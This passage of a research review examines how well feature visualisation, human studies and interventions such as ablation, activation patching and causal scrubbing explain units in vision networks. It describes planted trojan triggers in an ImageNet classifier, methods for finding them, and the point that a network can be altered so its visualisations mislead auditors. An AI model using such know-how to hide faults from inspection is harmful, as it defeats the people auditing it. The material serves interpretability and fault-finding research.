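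| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Even a plain weighted sum of pixels fails, because clipping hides the size of the weights. Two units with two pixels each might compute

*0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1*

*0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9*

Both units output their maximum of 1 for the image (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 for (0, 1), but for (1, 1) the first outputs 0.9 and the second 0.1. Limiting the norm instead of clipping the pixels would distinguish these units. Geirhos and colleagues also note that regularisation could make the prediction reliable for such functions.

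In the digit classifier, the optimised images showed the two templates but not how closely a digit had to match one of them for the model to put it in class 1, so Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had to fit both matching thresholds to real images.

### Guarantees and trained networks

The theorem describes the worst case, which may be rare in trained networks. Geirhos and colleagues defend their approach by noting that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily produce, but they leave open how often it does. Answering that would require knowing much more about which functions gradient descent tends to find.

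A guarantee for every possible function is probably too strict a standard, because hardly any observation could meet it. Geirhos and colleagues say that the theorem can be extended to top dataset examples. If a unit could compute any function, even its activations on all 60,000 MNIST training images would not determine its activation on the next image. People rely on test sets because they assume that new images will resemble the old ones and that the network will treat them similarly. Interpreting an optimised image requires a comparable assumption, that the unit's activation falls gradually as images become less like the optimised one. The theorem shows that researchers can't take this assumption for granted, but they can test it by measuring the unit's response to images that resemble the optimised one to different degrees.

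Some evidence suggests that trained units are not usually the worst case. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), people who saw optimised images predicted activations with 82 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction with the theorem, because the same guesses would be wrong for other functions with the same extremes. That is correct, but it matters in practice only if trained networks contain such functions. However, participants only had to distinguish extremely high activations from extremely low ones, so the experiment did not test the values in between.

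The theory also suggests that units closer to a weighted sum should be easier to interpret. To test this, the researchers took 84 units of InceptionV1 for which an earlier study had measured how well people could interpret them. For each unit, they started from 20 photographs that activated it strongly and optimised them further. The gradient of a weighted sum always points in the same direction, so they measured how much each unit's gradient changed direction between steps.

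Units whose gradient changed direction less during the first steps of optimisation were easier for people to interpret. The rank correlation between the size of this change and the interpretability score was −0.36, but it weakened when Geirhos and colleagues included all 512 steps. The optimisation path's distance from a straight line was almost uncorrelated with interpretability (0.02). The researchers call the evidence preliminary, which seems right because they tried two measures and many path lengths.

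### Settings chosen by eye

The images also depend on choices made by the people who produce them. An essay by the research group Explainable Intelligent Systems describes two levels of adjustment in feature visualisation. The optimisation adjusts the pixels to raise the activation, while the researchers adjust the penalties, transformations and other settings until the images make sense to them. The researchers keep settings that produce clearer pictures and discard those that produce noise.

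The essay compares choosing a visualisation method for its clear images to a psychologist trying several statistical analyses and reporting the one with a significant result. The network corresponds to the data, and the impression that a picture makes sense corresponds to the threshold for significance. Clear images therefore can't show that a network's units are interpretable, because the researchers chose the method that produces such images.

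Suppose a meaningless unit has a 10 per cent chance of producing a suggestive picture with any one setting. With ten independent settings, the chance of at least one such picture is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Real settings produce related images, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 10 per cent.

One choice that affects the image is when to stop optimising. For one of their illustrations, Geirhos and colleagues stopped optimising some images after 6 or 32 steps and others after 512, because those versions looked best. They note that there is no principled way to choose the number of steps.

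Most adjustments to the optimisation are meant to remove high-frequency patterns, which people find hard to interpret. According to Explainable Intelligent Systems, nobody has conclusively shown that such patterns are absent from natural images, so a classifier may use them. A penalty that removes them could then hide part of what the unit responds to.

Zhou and colleagues describe the influence of a penalty more precisely. The image that maximises *a(x) − λR(x)* is also the most probable image under the distribution

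*π(x) ∝ exp(a(x) − λR(x))*

A smoothness penalty is equivalent to assuming that smooth images are more common. The optimised image reflects that assumption as well as the unit, and a viewer can't tell from the image alone which features come from which.

The most probable image can be very unusual. Suppose each of an image's 784 pixels varies independently around grey, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The most probable image is plain grey, but samples typically lie at a distance of √784, or 28, from it, and almost none come close. Zhou and colleagues argue that an optimised image can be unrepresentative in the same way.

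Analysts can limit their influence on the images by tuning the settings on a few randomly chosen units, then fixing them before looking at the units of interest. Using the same settings on an untrained copy of the network shows how often they produce something suggestive by chance. Both precautions prevent a separate choice of settings for every unit, but the images are still biased because the tuning favours clear ones.

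### Exploring with the images

Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploration but not for confirmation, and the conference poster for *Don't trust your eyes* describes it as best for generating hypotheses. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's work on the digit classifier fits this advice, because they tested the inverted "1" separately by running it through the network.

The researchers also recommend always combining optimised images with other methods, including dataset examples, as *Feature Visualization* had done. Real images pass the sanity check by definition, but they can mislead in other ways, as the cows on grass show. Their paper also cites work in which other researchers altered a network to change its top dataset examples.

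Someone with access to a network can also modify it so that its visualisations are unrelated to its behaviour on real images, with almost no loss of accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise against relying on feature visualisation to audit a model that someone else trained. The risk is much smaller for researchers who study their own network.

Their last recommendation is to run the sanity check on every new visualisation method. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) did this for a method that starts from a real photograph *x₀* instead of noise. Leaving out the random transformations, it maximises

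*a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖*

where *h* is the embedding in an earlier layer. The second term keeps the network's response to the altered image close to its response to the original photograph. In early layers, this constraint strengthened details already in the photograph. When the method measured the distance in pixels instead, the changes were faint and spread across the image, while late layers produced distortions.

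*Feature Accentuation* again found that conventional visualisations had low correlations with real images of their class in most layers. The accentuated photographs had much higher correlations. With a moderate *λ*, they resembled real images of the class more closely than those images resembled each other, and the paper calls such accentuated photographs "supernatural".

Strengthening the features of a class can raise an image's score above that of real photographs without making the image a better explanation. For example, if each real image's activations are the sum of a pattern shared by the class and an equally variable, independent pattern of its own, two real images have a correlation of 0.5. An image with only the shared pattern has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each real image.

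The method also has a built-in advantage, because it starts from a photograph and penalises departures from that photograph's activations. An unaltered photograph would score well but explain nothing, so the score is informative only together with the increase in activation and the visible change in the image. That change can also mislead. When the researchers accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, the image changed considerably, although the network had found nothing like a bus in it. They therefore use a map of the regions that influence the target unit to hide changes elsewhere. They also acknowledge that realistic images don't guarantee good explanations, and that revealing a misleading cue may require an unnatural image.

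Researchers have used other measures for most of the newer generators. Of the measures that *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) applies to MACO, plausibility is the most similar to the sanity check, because it also compares images in the network's layers.

VITAL would be an interesting case for the check because it directly matches activations in intermediate layers. Görgün and colleagues found that matching only the outputs of the first and last blocks of a ResNet50 was enough to produce high-quality images, so the blocks in between, which need not be matched, would be a fairer test. Because VITAL ignores positions, its images could activate the right channels in the wrong places. The original check would count this as a difference unless it were changed to average each channel over its map.

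The same check can be adapted to a hidden unit, which has no class label. The unit's top dataset examples replace the photographs of the same class, and randomly chosen images replace those of other classes. If the unit is polysemantic, one should first sort the top examples by content and compare the generated image with each group separately, because the image may match one group, such as cats, but not another, such as cars.

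## Whether the images help people predict and debug a network

Researchers can test whether generated images help people understand a unit by showing people the images and asking them questions about the network that have known answers. Passing or failing the sanity check doesn't establish whether an image helps.

### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people two photographs, one that activated a unit of InceptionV1 very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and asked them to pick the one with the stronger activation. To help them choose, participants saw nine reference images with high activations and nine with low ones. These were either optimised images, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, or real photographs.

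In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with optimised images and 92 per cent with real ones. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with real images and were more often confident in their correct answers. Without reference images, they did little better than chance.

Part of any such score is luck. Someone who knows the answer in a share *k* of the trials and guesses in the rest has an accuracy of

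*a = k + (1 − k)c*

where *c* is the chance of guessing correctly. With *c* = 0.5, an accuracy of 82 per cent corresponds to knowing the answer 64 per cent of the time, and 92 per cent corresponds to 84 per cent. The optimised images therefore helped a great deal, but the real ones helped more.

In the second experiment, 23 people were 91 per cent accurate with real images and 72 per cent accurate with optimised ones. When they saw only one strongly activating image, as in many publications, accuracy fell to 73 and 64 per cent. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Units that researchers had picked for their clear pictures were slightly, but not significantly, easier than random ones. Published examples are usually hand-picked, so this result is somewhat reassuring.

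Real reference images arguably have an unfair advantage because the two photographs in the question are also real. Borowski's team reply that the purpose is to explain how units behave on natural images. This is a good reply if the goal is to know which photographs activate a unit, but participants can do the task without knowing why those photographs activate it. For example, they can match a photograph of a bird on a branch to similar ones without knowing whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch.

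### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task that does depend on knowing what causes a unit to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each partly covered by a plain square. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. If a unit responds to birds, covering the bird should lower its activation more than covering the branch the bird is sitting on.

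The researchers tested 18 units of InceptionV1 under five conditions, with 50 crowdworkers in each. People who saw no reference images were right 60 per cent of the time, probably because they could guess that the main object mattered. Accuracy was about 67 per cent with optimised images, and 66 to 67 per cent with real images, with a mixture of both, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important spot. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others. Two of the researchers took the test and scored just 1 to 6 percentage points higher, so lack of effort or experience doesn't explain the low scores.

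Simple rules that ignore the unit completely came close to these results. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible was correct 63 per cent of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose square covered the more uniform area. People scored about seven points higher with the references than without them, but only about four points higher than either rule.

This is fairly strong evidence against optimised images giving people a special understanding of causes. It's weaker evidence that they give none, because the squares were all the same size and could cover several things at once, and some pairs of copies had very similar activations. People tended to do better when the activations were further apart. Results also varied a lot between units. One high-scoring unit seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern that was easy to spot in every kind of reference image. For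 a low-scoring unit, neither the reference images nor the photographs had an obvious theme.

### Newer models and less extreme photographs

Models larger than InceptionV1, which dates from 2014, might have units that are easier to understand, because a model with more units has less need to store several properties in each. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) by repeating the two-photograph task on nine models, from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million labelled images, and others on 400 million captioned images. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks.

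With real reference images, people scored about 80 per cent on every model, and most of the differences between models weren't significant. Neither more parameters nor more training data helped, and the newest architectures did slightly worse than InceptionV1. Optimised images helped less than real ones for every model the researchers tested them on. The researchers left vision transformers out of this test because they knew of no generally accepted way to make optimised images for them.

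For optimised images, scores even seemed to fall as the models became more accurate. But researchers had developed the optimisation method mainly on InceptionV1, so the lower scores may reflect worse images rather than units that are harder to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel reduced this problem by adjusting the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each model, but they couldn't revisit every setting. Optimised images were much more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary ResNet-50, though real images worked better for both.

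The most worrying result came from a small change to the task. For two of the models, the researchers replaced the most extreme photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, which still activate the unit more than 99% of photographs do. Accuracy fell sharply with real references and almost to chance with optimised images. With real references, it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that people understood well in the easy version were not reliably easy to understand in the harder ones.

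The theorem about extremes allows for this failure but can't show that it happens in trained networks. One possible explanation is that moderate activations have a different cause from extreme ones, as in a polysemantic unit. In that case, reference images from the top of the range would be the wrong guide to moderate activations. The researchers looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found a single smooth one. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since two causes can produce overlapping activations.

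In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and Goetschalckx (2026) asked people to predict where in a new image a vision transformer's feature would be active and to identify what the feature represents. They analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people, covering six models. The general-purpose models DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP were consistently harder to interpret than transformers of similar size trained on labels. Interpretability was unrelated to performance on any of the benchmarks they examined, so there was no trade-off between the two. The tidy colour maps that principal component analysis produces for DINOv2 therefore don't guarantee that its individual features are easy to understand.

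### Finding planted faults

One practical reason to predict a unit's activation is to find out when a network will go wrong. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this on the ImageNet classifier that Casper later used for his competition. The paper studied 12 of the faults planted in the classifier, each set off by a different trigger. For example, a fork in the picture could make the classifier answer "cicada". Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face, four were visual styles applied to the whole image, such as wood grain, and four were everyday objects, such as the fork.

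The researchers knew the triggers, so they could mark people's answers as right or wrong. For each fault, each method produced 100 images aimed at the network's wrong answer, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the method's objective. Participants used these to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. A different group of 100 people saw each method's images, and another group saw the images from all nine methods.

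The researchers used feature visualisation to optimise images either for the output of the wrong class or for ten hidden units that contribute to it. They drew these images with both the Fourier method and a CPPN, a small network that generates the picture. Adversarial patches are images that change the network's answer when pasted onto a photograph of something else. Robust feature-level adversaries make such patches with an image generator, either by adjusting its internal activations or by retraining it. SNAFUE searches for real images whose embeddings resemble those of these patches. TABOR is an older method for recovering triggers. The table averages the results over each type of fault.

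| Images shown | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Fourier method, hidden units | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Fourier method, class output | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| CPPN, hidden units | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| CPPN, class output | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Robust adversaries, adjusted generator | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
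| Robust adversaries, retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The 49 per cent record that Casper later challenged others to beat therefore came from combining methods, and the best single method scored only slightly lower. If people guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, a score of 49 per cent means they knew it about 42 per cent of the time.

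The Fourier method, the standard form of feature visualisation, was no better than guessing. Changing only how the optimisation represents the image raised the score for the class output from 12 to 37 per cent. Someone who had tried only the Fourier method might have concluded that the network had no fault.

The averages also hide large differences between faults. With the CPPN images of the class output, 97 per cent of people recognised the smiley face but only 1 per cent recognised the strawberry. That is so far below the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing that the images must have pointed people towards a wrong option. With images from the retrained generator, everyone recognised the sandwich but only 1 per cent recognised the fork. A method's average doesn't show which faults people will miss, which is a good reason to use several methods together, even though the combination didn't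 do significantly better than the best single method.

Images of hidden units were less useful than images of the class output. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through many units at once, and that pictures of single units add irrelevant details. The way they chose the units may also have contributed. They doubled each unit's activation on ordinary validation images and kept the ten units for which this raised the wrong class's output most on average. A unit that responds only to the trigger has zero activation on most of those images, and doubling zero changes nothing, so the procedure would tend to miss the units that could reveal the fault.

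*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes other teams' attempts to improve on these results. The table below gives MIT CSAIL's ranking of the four featured entries, and the middle column shows how many additional, secret faults each team found.

| Entry | Secret faults found | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | 4 of 4 | Retrains an image generator to make patches that cause the wrong answer without resembling its class |
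| Moore and colleagues | 3 of 4 | Optimises a rough trigger, describes it in words and redraws it with a diffusion model |
| Nicolson | 4 of 4 | Lists words for concepts that affect the class output |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | 3 of 4 | Optimises varied images for the class output, with weak constraints |

Yun's team set a record for helping people identify the original 12 triggers. The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Another entrant, Nguyen, used the existing SNAFUE method and found only the spoon.

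Tagade and Rumbelow's entry is the closest to ordinary feature visualisation. They found that maximising the class output favoured the class's normal features and tended to hide the trigger. For example, an image optimised for "cicada" can show a cicada without the fork that acts as the trigger. They therefore replaced this objective with one based on cosine similarity, but the problem partly remained. The entries from Yun's and Moore's teams address it by penalising images that resemble the wrong class.

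Both entries that found all four secret faults also had help that is rarely available in real debugging. Nicolson compared the faulty network with a normal ImageNet classifier and kept the concepts that only the faulty one was sensitive to. Yun's method also used differences between a faulty and a normal network. Someone who suspects an unknown fault in a new model may have no clean version to compare it with, and won't have the name of the wrong class or a list of eight possible triggers. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn planted faults unusually strongly, so natural ones may be harder to find.

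No method in either round reliably helped people find the style faults, even though the styles caused the wrong answer in 82 to 100 per cent of test images. The everyday objects were much easier to identify, although they caused the wrong answer in only 31 to 43 per cent. People can name a sandwich from a rough picture of one, but an image optimised for a texture may just look badly regularised.

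### When to use real images

Optimised images score very differently across the experiments, partly because the experiments use different inputs. Both versions of the prediction task used photographs from the dataset. Real examples helped people more than optimised images did when they had to choose between two photographs, and equally when they had to judge the effect of covering one. Real examples also take less work to find, so they are the better first choice for learning how a unit behaves on ordinary inputs.

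A planted patch, by contrast, never occurs in an ordinary photograph, so sorting the dataset would not reveal it. Here a generated image can show what real examples can't, as with the digit classifier's inverted "1".

The case is less clear for everyday objects, because ordinary photographs do contain forks. Someone could have found the fault by looking through the photographs that the network wrongly labelled "cicada", if those had often shown forks. The benchmark doesn't include this comparison, although Casper and colleagues say that inspecting a network's behaviour on available data can work as well as an interpretability tool. They tested 16 saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an image that influence the answer. Even on images that contained a trigger patch, most struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector.

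None of these experiments included MACO, VITAL or EnergyDPS, so these newer generators might narrow the gap to real images in the prediction tasks. But more realistic images wouldn't necessarily help people find faults. SNAFUE used only real images, and it worked very well for objects but poorly for patches.

### Automated descriptions and experiments

Tests with people are too expensive to cover a whole network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate that testing the roughly 7,000 units of InceptionV1 would cost about $25,000, or about $3.60 per unit. They published the participants' responses so that others could develop an automatic measure that agrees with people. They first tried measuring how rarely a unit activates and how concentrated its activation is within an image, but neither predicted how well people understood the unit.

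Automatic scores need checking against people before anyone relies on them. When Casper and colleagues gave their multiple-choice test to CLIP, the results nearly reversed the human ranking. CLIP's average confidence in the right answer was highest, at 21 per cent, for the Fourier images of the class output, where people were only guessing, and lowest, at 6 per cent, for the method that helped people most. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) reports a milder mismatch for explanations of an emotion classifier. When the researchers masked parts of the images, people's accuracy differed clearly between explanation methods, but the classifier's accuracy didn't.

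Other researchers automate the description itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that this approach assumes manual analysis is the bottleneck. The cost of human testing supports that assumption, but the 99th-percentile result suggests that manual analysis isn't the only problem. A program that looks only at a unit's top images misses the same information as a person who does so, so its descriptions will also be incomplete, even though it produces them faster.

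MAIA, an agent built on a language model that can process images, tries to get around this by designing and running experiments before settling on a description. If a unit seems to respond to birds, a sensible experiment would be to test it on branches without birds and birds without branches. *AnyBottle* (2026) contrasts this with the usual practice of naming a unit in a single pass that takes little compute, and describes MAIA as impractical for the thousands of features in a sparse autoencoder. *AnyBottle* first selects the few features that a classifier needs, so that using the agent on them is practical.

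*Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which uses crowdworkers to evaluate automatic descriptions, reports that running the MAIA agent on 100 random units cost about $65 for a ResNet-50 layer and $116 for a vision transformer layer. At those prices, 10,000 features would cost $6,500 to $11,600. MAIA also produced no description on its first attempt for about 10 of the ResNet units and 20 of the transformer units, so the researchers had to run it again.

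Using a description to predict something new is a more convincing way to check it. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) does this for neurons in the visual cortex of macaques, using a "digital twin", a model that predicts how each neuron responds to an image. The procedure converts a large collection of photographs into written descriptions, finds the photographs that excite and suppress a neuron most, and summarises their descriptions as a hypothesis about what the neuron does and doesn't prefer. It then generates new images from the hypothesis alone and checks whether the twin responds as predicted.

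The last step is valuable because a wrong description should produce images that fail to activate the unit. If the unit responds to branches and the description mentions only birds, images of birds in flight should leave it inactive. This test is less reliable for neurons because the twin may not match the animal. An artificial network needs no twin, since researchers can run the new images through the network itself. They could also easily generate images that match the description only partly, to test the moderate activations that people found hard to predict.

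## Testing the hypothesis by intervention

Testing a description on new images can show whether it predicts when a unit activates, but finding out how the activation affects the network's output requires an intervention.

### Predictions that can fail

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn divide the 200-unit layer into 48 "1" detectors, 31 inverse detectors and 121 idle units. This division gives a separate prediction for each group and each kind of image.

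| Change to the network | Images close to the clue | Images in between | Images close to the inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the 48 "1" detectors | Class 1 becomes 0 | No change | No change |
| Switch off the 31 inverse detectors | No change | No change | Class 1 becomes 0 |
| Switch off both groups | Class 1 becomes 0 | No change | Class 1 becomes 0 |
| Give the 121 idle units random values | No change | No change | No change |

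Eight of the twelve entries predict no change, and these are the stricter tests of the hypothesis. Damaging a large part of a network usually changes some answers, so a drop in agreement is weak evidence by itself. If switching off the "1" detectors also changed the answers for images close to the inverse, those units would be doing something the hypothesis leaves out.

It helps to write down the table and the amount of disagreement that would count as failure before running anything, because a partial effect is easy to explain afterwards. A useful control is to switch off the same number of randomly chosen units. If that reduces the model's performance on the same images just as much, the choice of units explains little.

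Casper lists three ways to evaluate an interpretability tool: using it to predict how a network handles interesting new inputs, to control the network by changing its parameters, or to replace the network with a simpler equivalent. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's fitted rule is a replacement, but a rule can reproduce the network's answers without using the same steps. Their explanation, set out in the table above, also covers the steps the network uses.

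### Ways to remove a unit's contribution

The main choice in an ablation is which value replaces the unit's activation.

*Zero ablation* sets the activation to 0. It takes one extra run per image and relies on 0 meaning "nothing detected". That is often true after a ReLU, but a unit without one may have some other value when it detects nothing.

*Mean ablation* replaces a unit's output with its average over the dataset. This preserves the unit's average contribution to the next layer, on the assumption that the average is a neutral value. But a unit that outputs 10 on a tenth of images and 0 on the rest has an average of 1, which it never outputs. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation in convolutional networks trained on small photographs.

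*Minimum ablation* replaces a unit's activation with its lowest value in the dataset. This assumes that the unit rests at its minimum and signals only by rising above it, so the method is wrong for a unit that signals one thing by rising and another by falling. A single odd image can also set the minimum, so it helps to compare that value with the unit's most common activation.

*Resampling ablation* replaces the unit's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen donor image, so the value is always one that the unit really produces. The result depends on the donor, so one has to repeat the test with several donors and average the results.

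A made-up network shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the logit difference is *a + b + 1*. The "1" detector *a* is 5 on images close to the clue and 0 on all others. The inverse detector *b* is 3 on images close to the inverse and −2 on all others. A quarter of the images are close to the clue, a quarter are close to the inverse, and half are in between. The average of *b* is then ¾ × (−2) + ¼ × 3 = −0.75. The table shows the logit difference after each way of ablating *b*, where positive values mean class 1.

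| Image | No ablation | Zero | Mean | Minimum | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the clue | 4 | 6 | 5.25 | 4 | 4 or 9 |
| In between | −1 | 1 | 0.25 | −1 | −1 or 4 |
| Close to the inverse | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | −1 | −1 or 4 |

Zeroing *b* puts every image in class 1. This makes the detector seem to have no effect on the images it detects and a large effect on those it doesn't, which is the reverse of the truth. Mean ablation causes the same problem. Only minimum ablation gives the predicted result, changing the answer for images close to the inverse and for no others. Resampling gives the same answers as minimum ablation three times in four. In the remaining cases, the image supplying the replacement value is close to the inverse, so the swap switches the detector on.

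### Ablating the detectors

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn saw something similar in the real network. They first tried zero ablation, expecting it to work because the detectors respond only to special patterns, but zeroing the inverse detectors pushed almost every image into class 1. They explained that these units have a baseline below zero, so setting them to zero partly switches them on.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with StefanHex's list of layers, in which a ReLU follows the 200 units. If the ablated values came before the ReLU, raising a unit from −2 to 0 would change nothing, because the ReLU outputs 0 for both. If they came after the ReLU, no unit could rest below zero. A group of units could still lower the logit difference at rest if its output weights were negative, but more activity would then push the output towards class 0, the opposite of what the detectors do.

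The ablation results therefore suggest that negative values reach the output weights, and that the network has no ordinary ReLU at that point. But a ReLU would make it easier to explain why 121 units are idle, since it can leave a unit stuck at zero. Printing the lowest value that the output weights receive from each unit would settle the question. This is a sensible check before any ablation, and it would have revealed the problem with zero straight away.

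Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also split the logit difference into the contributions of the two groups. Most images activated one group or neither, which fits the two arms of the V. When they divided the dataset by similarity to the clue, in each half only the expected group made a positive contribution.

They then repeated the ablations using each unit's minimum. Ablating either group lowered the logit difference. On images more similar to the inverse, ablating the inverse detectors reduced agreement with the network's original answers to about 50 per cent, while ablating the "1" detectors had barely any effect. On images more similar to the clue, the effects were reversed. Ablating both groups destroyed performance on both sets of images.

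The hypothesis predicts that, without its detectors, the network will answer class 0 for every image in that half. By the fitted rule, about 17,000 class 1 images lie near the clue and 14,000 near the inverse. If each half of the dataset has 30,000 images, agreement should fall to about 43 and 53 per cent respectively. These scores are close to the 50 per cent that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn describe as random chance. Counting the changes in each direction would distinguish the predicted behaviour from random answers, because the hypothesis predicts changes only from class 1 to class 0.

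The ablations showed that zero was not the resting level and that each group matters only for its own kind of image. However, the hypothesis was easy to test in this layer because the logit difference is a weighted sum of the 200 units, so one can calculate the effect of every ablation by multiplying the change in each unit's activation by its output weight. In earlier layers, one has to run the rest of the network to find the effect, and the effects of several ablations may not add up.

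### Activation patching

Activation patching also copies activations from another input, but that input is chosen to differ from the original in a known way, so the method can test what a unit represents as well as whether it matters. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with addition in *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods for language models. They suppose that a model working out 17 + 25 has an internal variable for the carried one. The sum 30 + 47 has no carry. If only the carry variable is copied from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25, the model should answer 32, because it adds the tens without the carried one.

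The answer 32 is wrong for both sums, so random damage is unlikely to produce it. A similar test on the digit classifier would copy the activations of the 48 units that detect a "1" from the clue to an ordinary digit in class 0. The model should then put that digit in class 1. Copying the activations of the 121 idle units should change nothing. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn don't report this test, though their later swaps test much of the same thing.

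The student project *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples* used patching on GoogLeNet, another name for InceptionV1. It ran the network on an adversarial image and copied in activations from a run on an ordinary image. Patching individual neurons or circuits could restore the original class, but which activations to patch depended on both the true class and the attack's target class, so no single set of units explained the attacks in general.

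Testing *n* components separately requires about *n* runs of the network per pair of inputs. Attribution patching is a cheaper approximation, which estimates all the effects together from the gradient of the output *m*:

*effect ≈ (h′ − h) × ∂m/∂h*

This works well only if the gradient stays roughly constant between *h* and *h′*. Suppose a unit's value before a ReLU rises from −2 to 3 and the output equals the value after the ReLU. The true effect is 3, but the gradient at −2 is zero, so the estimate is 0. Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values. At −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the gradient is 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, which averages 0.6. Multiplying by the change of 5 gives 3.

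Mueller and colleagues used patching and ablation to find circuits, the connections a model needs for a task, then measured how closely a model with only those connections matched the full one. Their score is the average mismatch across circuits of different sizes, so 0 is best. When GPT-2 had to complete a sentence with the right name, attribution patching scored 0.03 with activations from chosen donor inputs and 0.28 with mean ablation, while random circuits scored 0.75. The comparison somewhat favours the donor inputs, because the researchers also used that kind of donor to evaluate the circuits.

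### Causal scrubbing

Patching usually tests one part of an explanation at a time. Causal scrubbing tests all of it together. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022), who introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing*, start from the idea that a hypothesis about a network implies that many activations are interchangeable. If a unit only reports whether an image is close to the clue, its activation on one such image should do just as well on another. The procedure is:

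1. Write the hypothesis as a small diagram of computations, and match each step to a part of the network.
2. Choose an image to test, and start from the output.
3. For each part that feeds into the output, work out the value that the hypothesis assigns to it on this image. Choose a random donor image for which the hypothesis assigns the same value.
4. Work backwards. Each part's activation depends on earlier parts, and each of those gets its own donor, which has to match on whatever the hypothesis says the earlier part computes.
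5. Give every part that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant an activation from an unrelated image.
6. Run the network with all these replacements, repeat this for many images and donors, and compare the average behaviour with the original.

If the hypothesis is right, the replacements shouldn't affect performance. If a unit also carries information that the hypothesis ignores, a random donor will usually have the wrong information, and performance will fall. This test takes many more runs than ablating a few groups, and much more thought, because the researcher has to specify what every part does.

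Testing the digit classifier took only one round of replacements because the hypothesis concerned a single layer. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used the fitted rule to divide the images into three regions and replaced the activations of all 200 units in the same run. The table shows the permitted donors.

| Units | Image close to the clue | Image in between | Image close to the inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
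| 48 "1" detectors | An image with a similar score | Any image not close to the clue | Any image not close to the clue |
| 31 inverse detectors | Any image not close to the inverse | Any image not close to the inverse | An image with a similar score |
| 121 idle units | Any image | Any image | Any image |

The score is the dot product from the fitted rule. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn varied the largest difference they counted as "similar" from 0.01 to 10 per cent. The network kept its original answer for 93 to 94 per cent of images, and this share fell below 93 per cent only when they allowed differences of more than 1 per cent.

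Completely random replacements would match the original answer about 50 per cent of the time, because the two classes are nearly equal in size. On a scale from that baseline to perfect agreement, 93 to 94 per cent is 86 to 88 per cent of the way, which is still a strong result for a test that replaced every activation in the layer. Unlike the V-shaped plot, the test confirmed that the 121 units can take random values with little harm, and that the detectors can exchange activations between images that look quite different but have similar scores.

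Heimersheim and Hobbhahn interpret the other 6 per cent as behaviour that doesn't fit their hypothesis. Much of it could come from the rule used to choose the donors. The rule disagrees with the network on 3.8 per cent of images, so a replacement can fail because the tested image is one of these exceptions or because the donor is. If each image had one donor and the exceptions were independent, the network would keep its answer on

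*0.962² + 0.038² = 0.927*

or 92.7 per cent of images. The real test used several donors per image, so this is only a rough estimate, but it comes close to the measured figure without assuming any further mechanism.

Failures near the rule's two thresholds would suggest that the hypothesis is right about the units but slightly wrong about the boundaries. This is quite likely, since Casper's true rule used a different measure of distance and the network had learned it imperfectly. Failures far from the thresholds would suggest that some units respond to something the hypothesis leaves out. The network's 4.4 per cent error rate can't directly explain the gap, because the test compares the altered network's answers with its original ones, including the mistakes.

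### Selective units and important units

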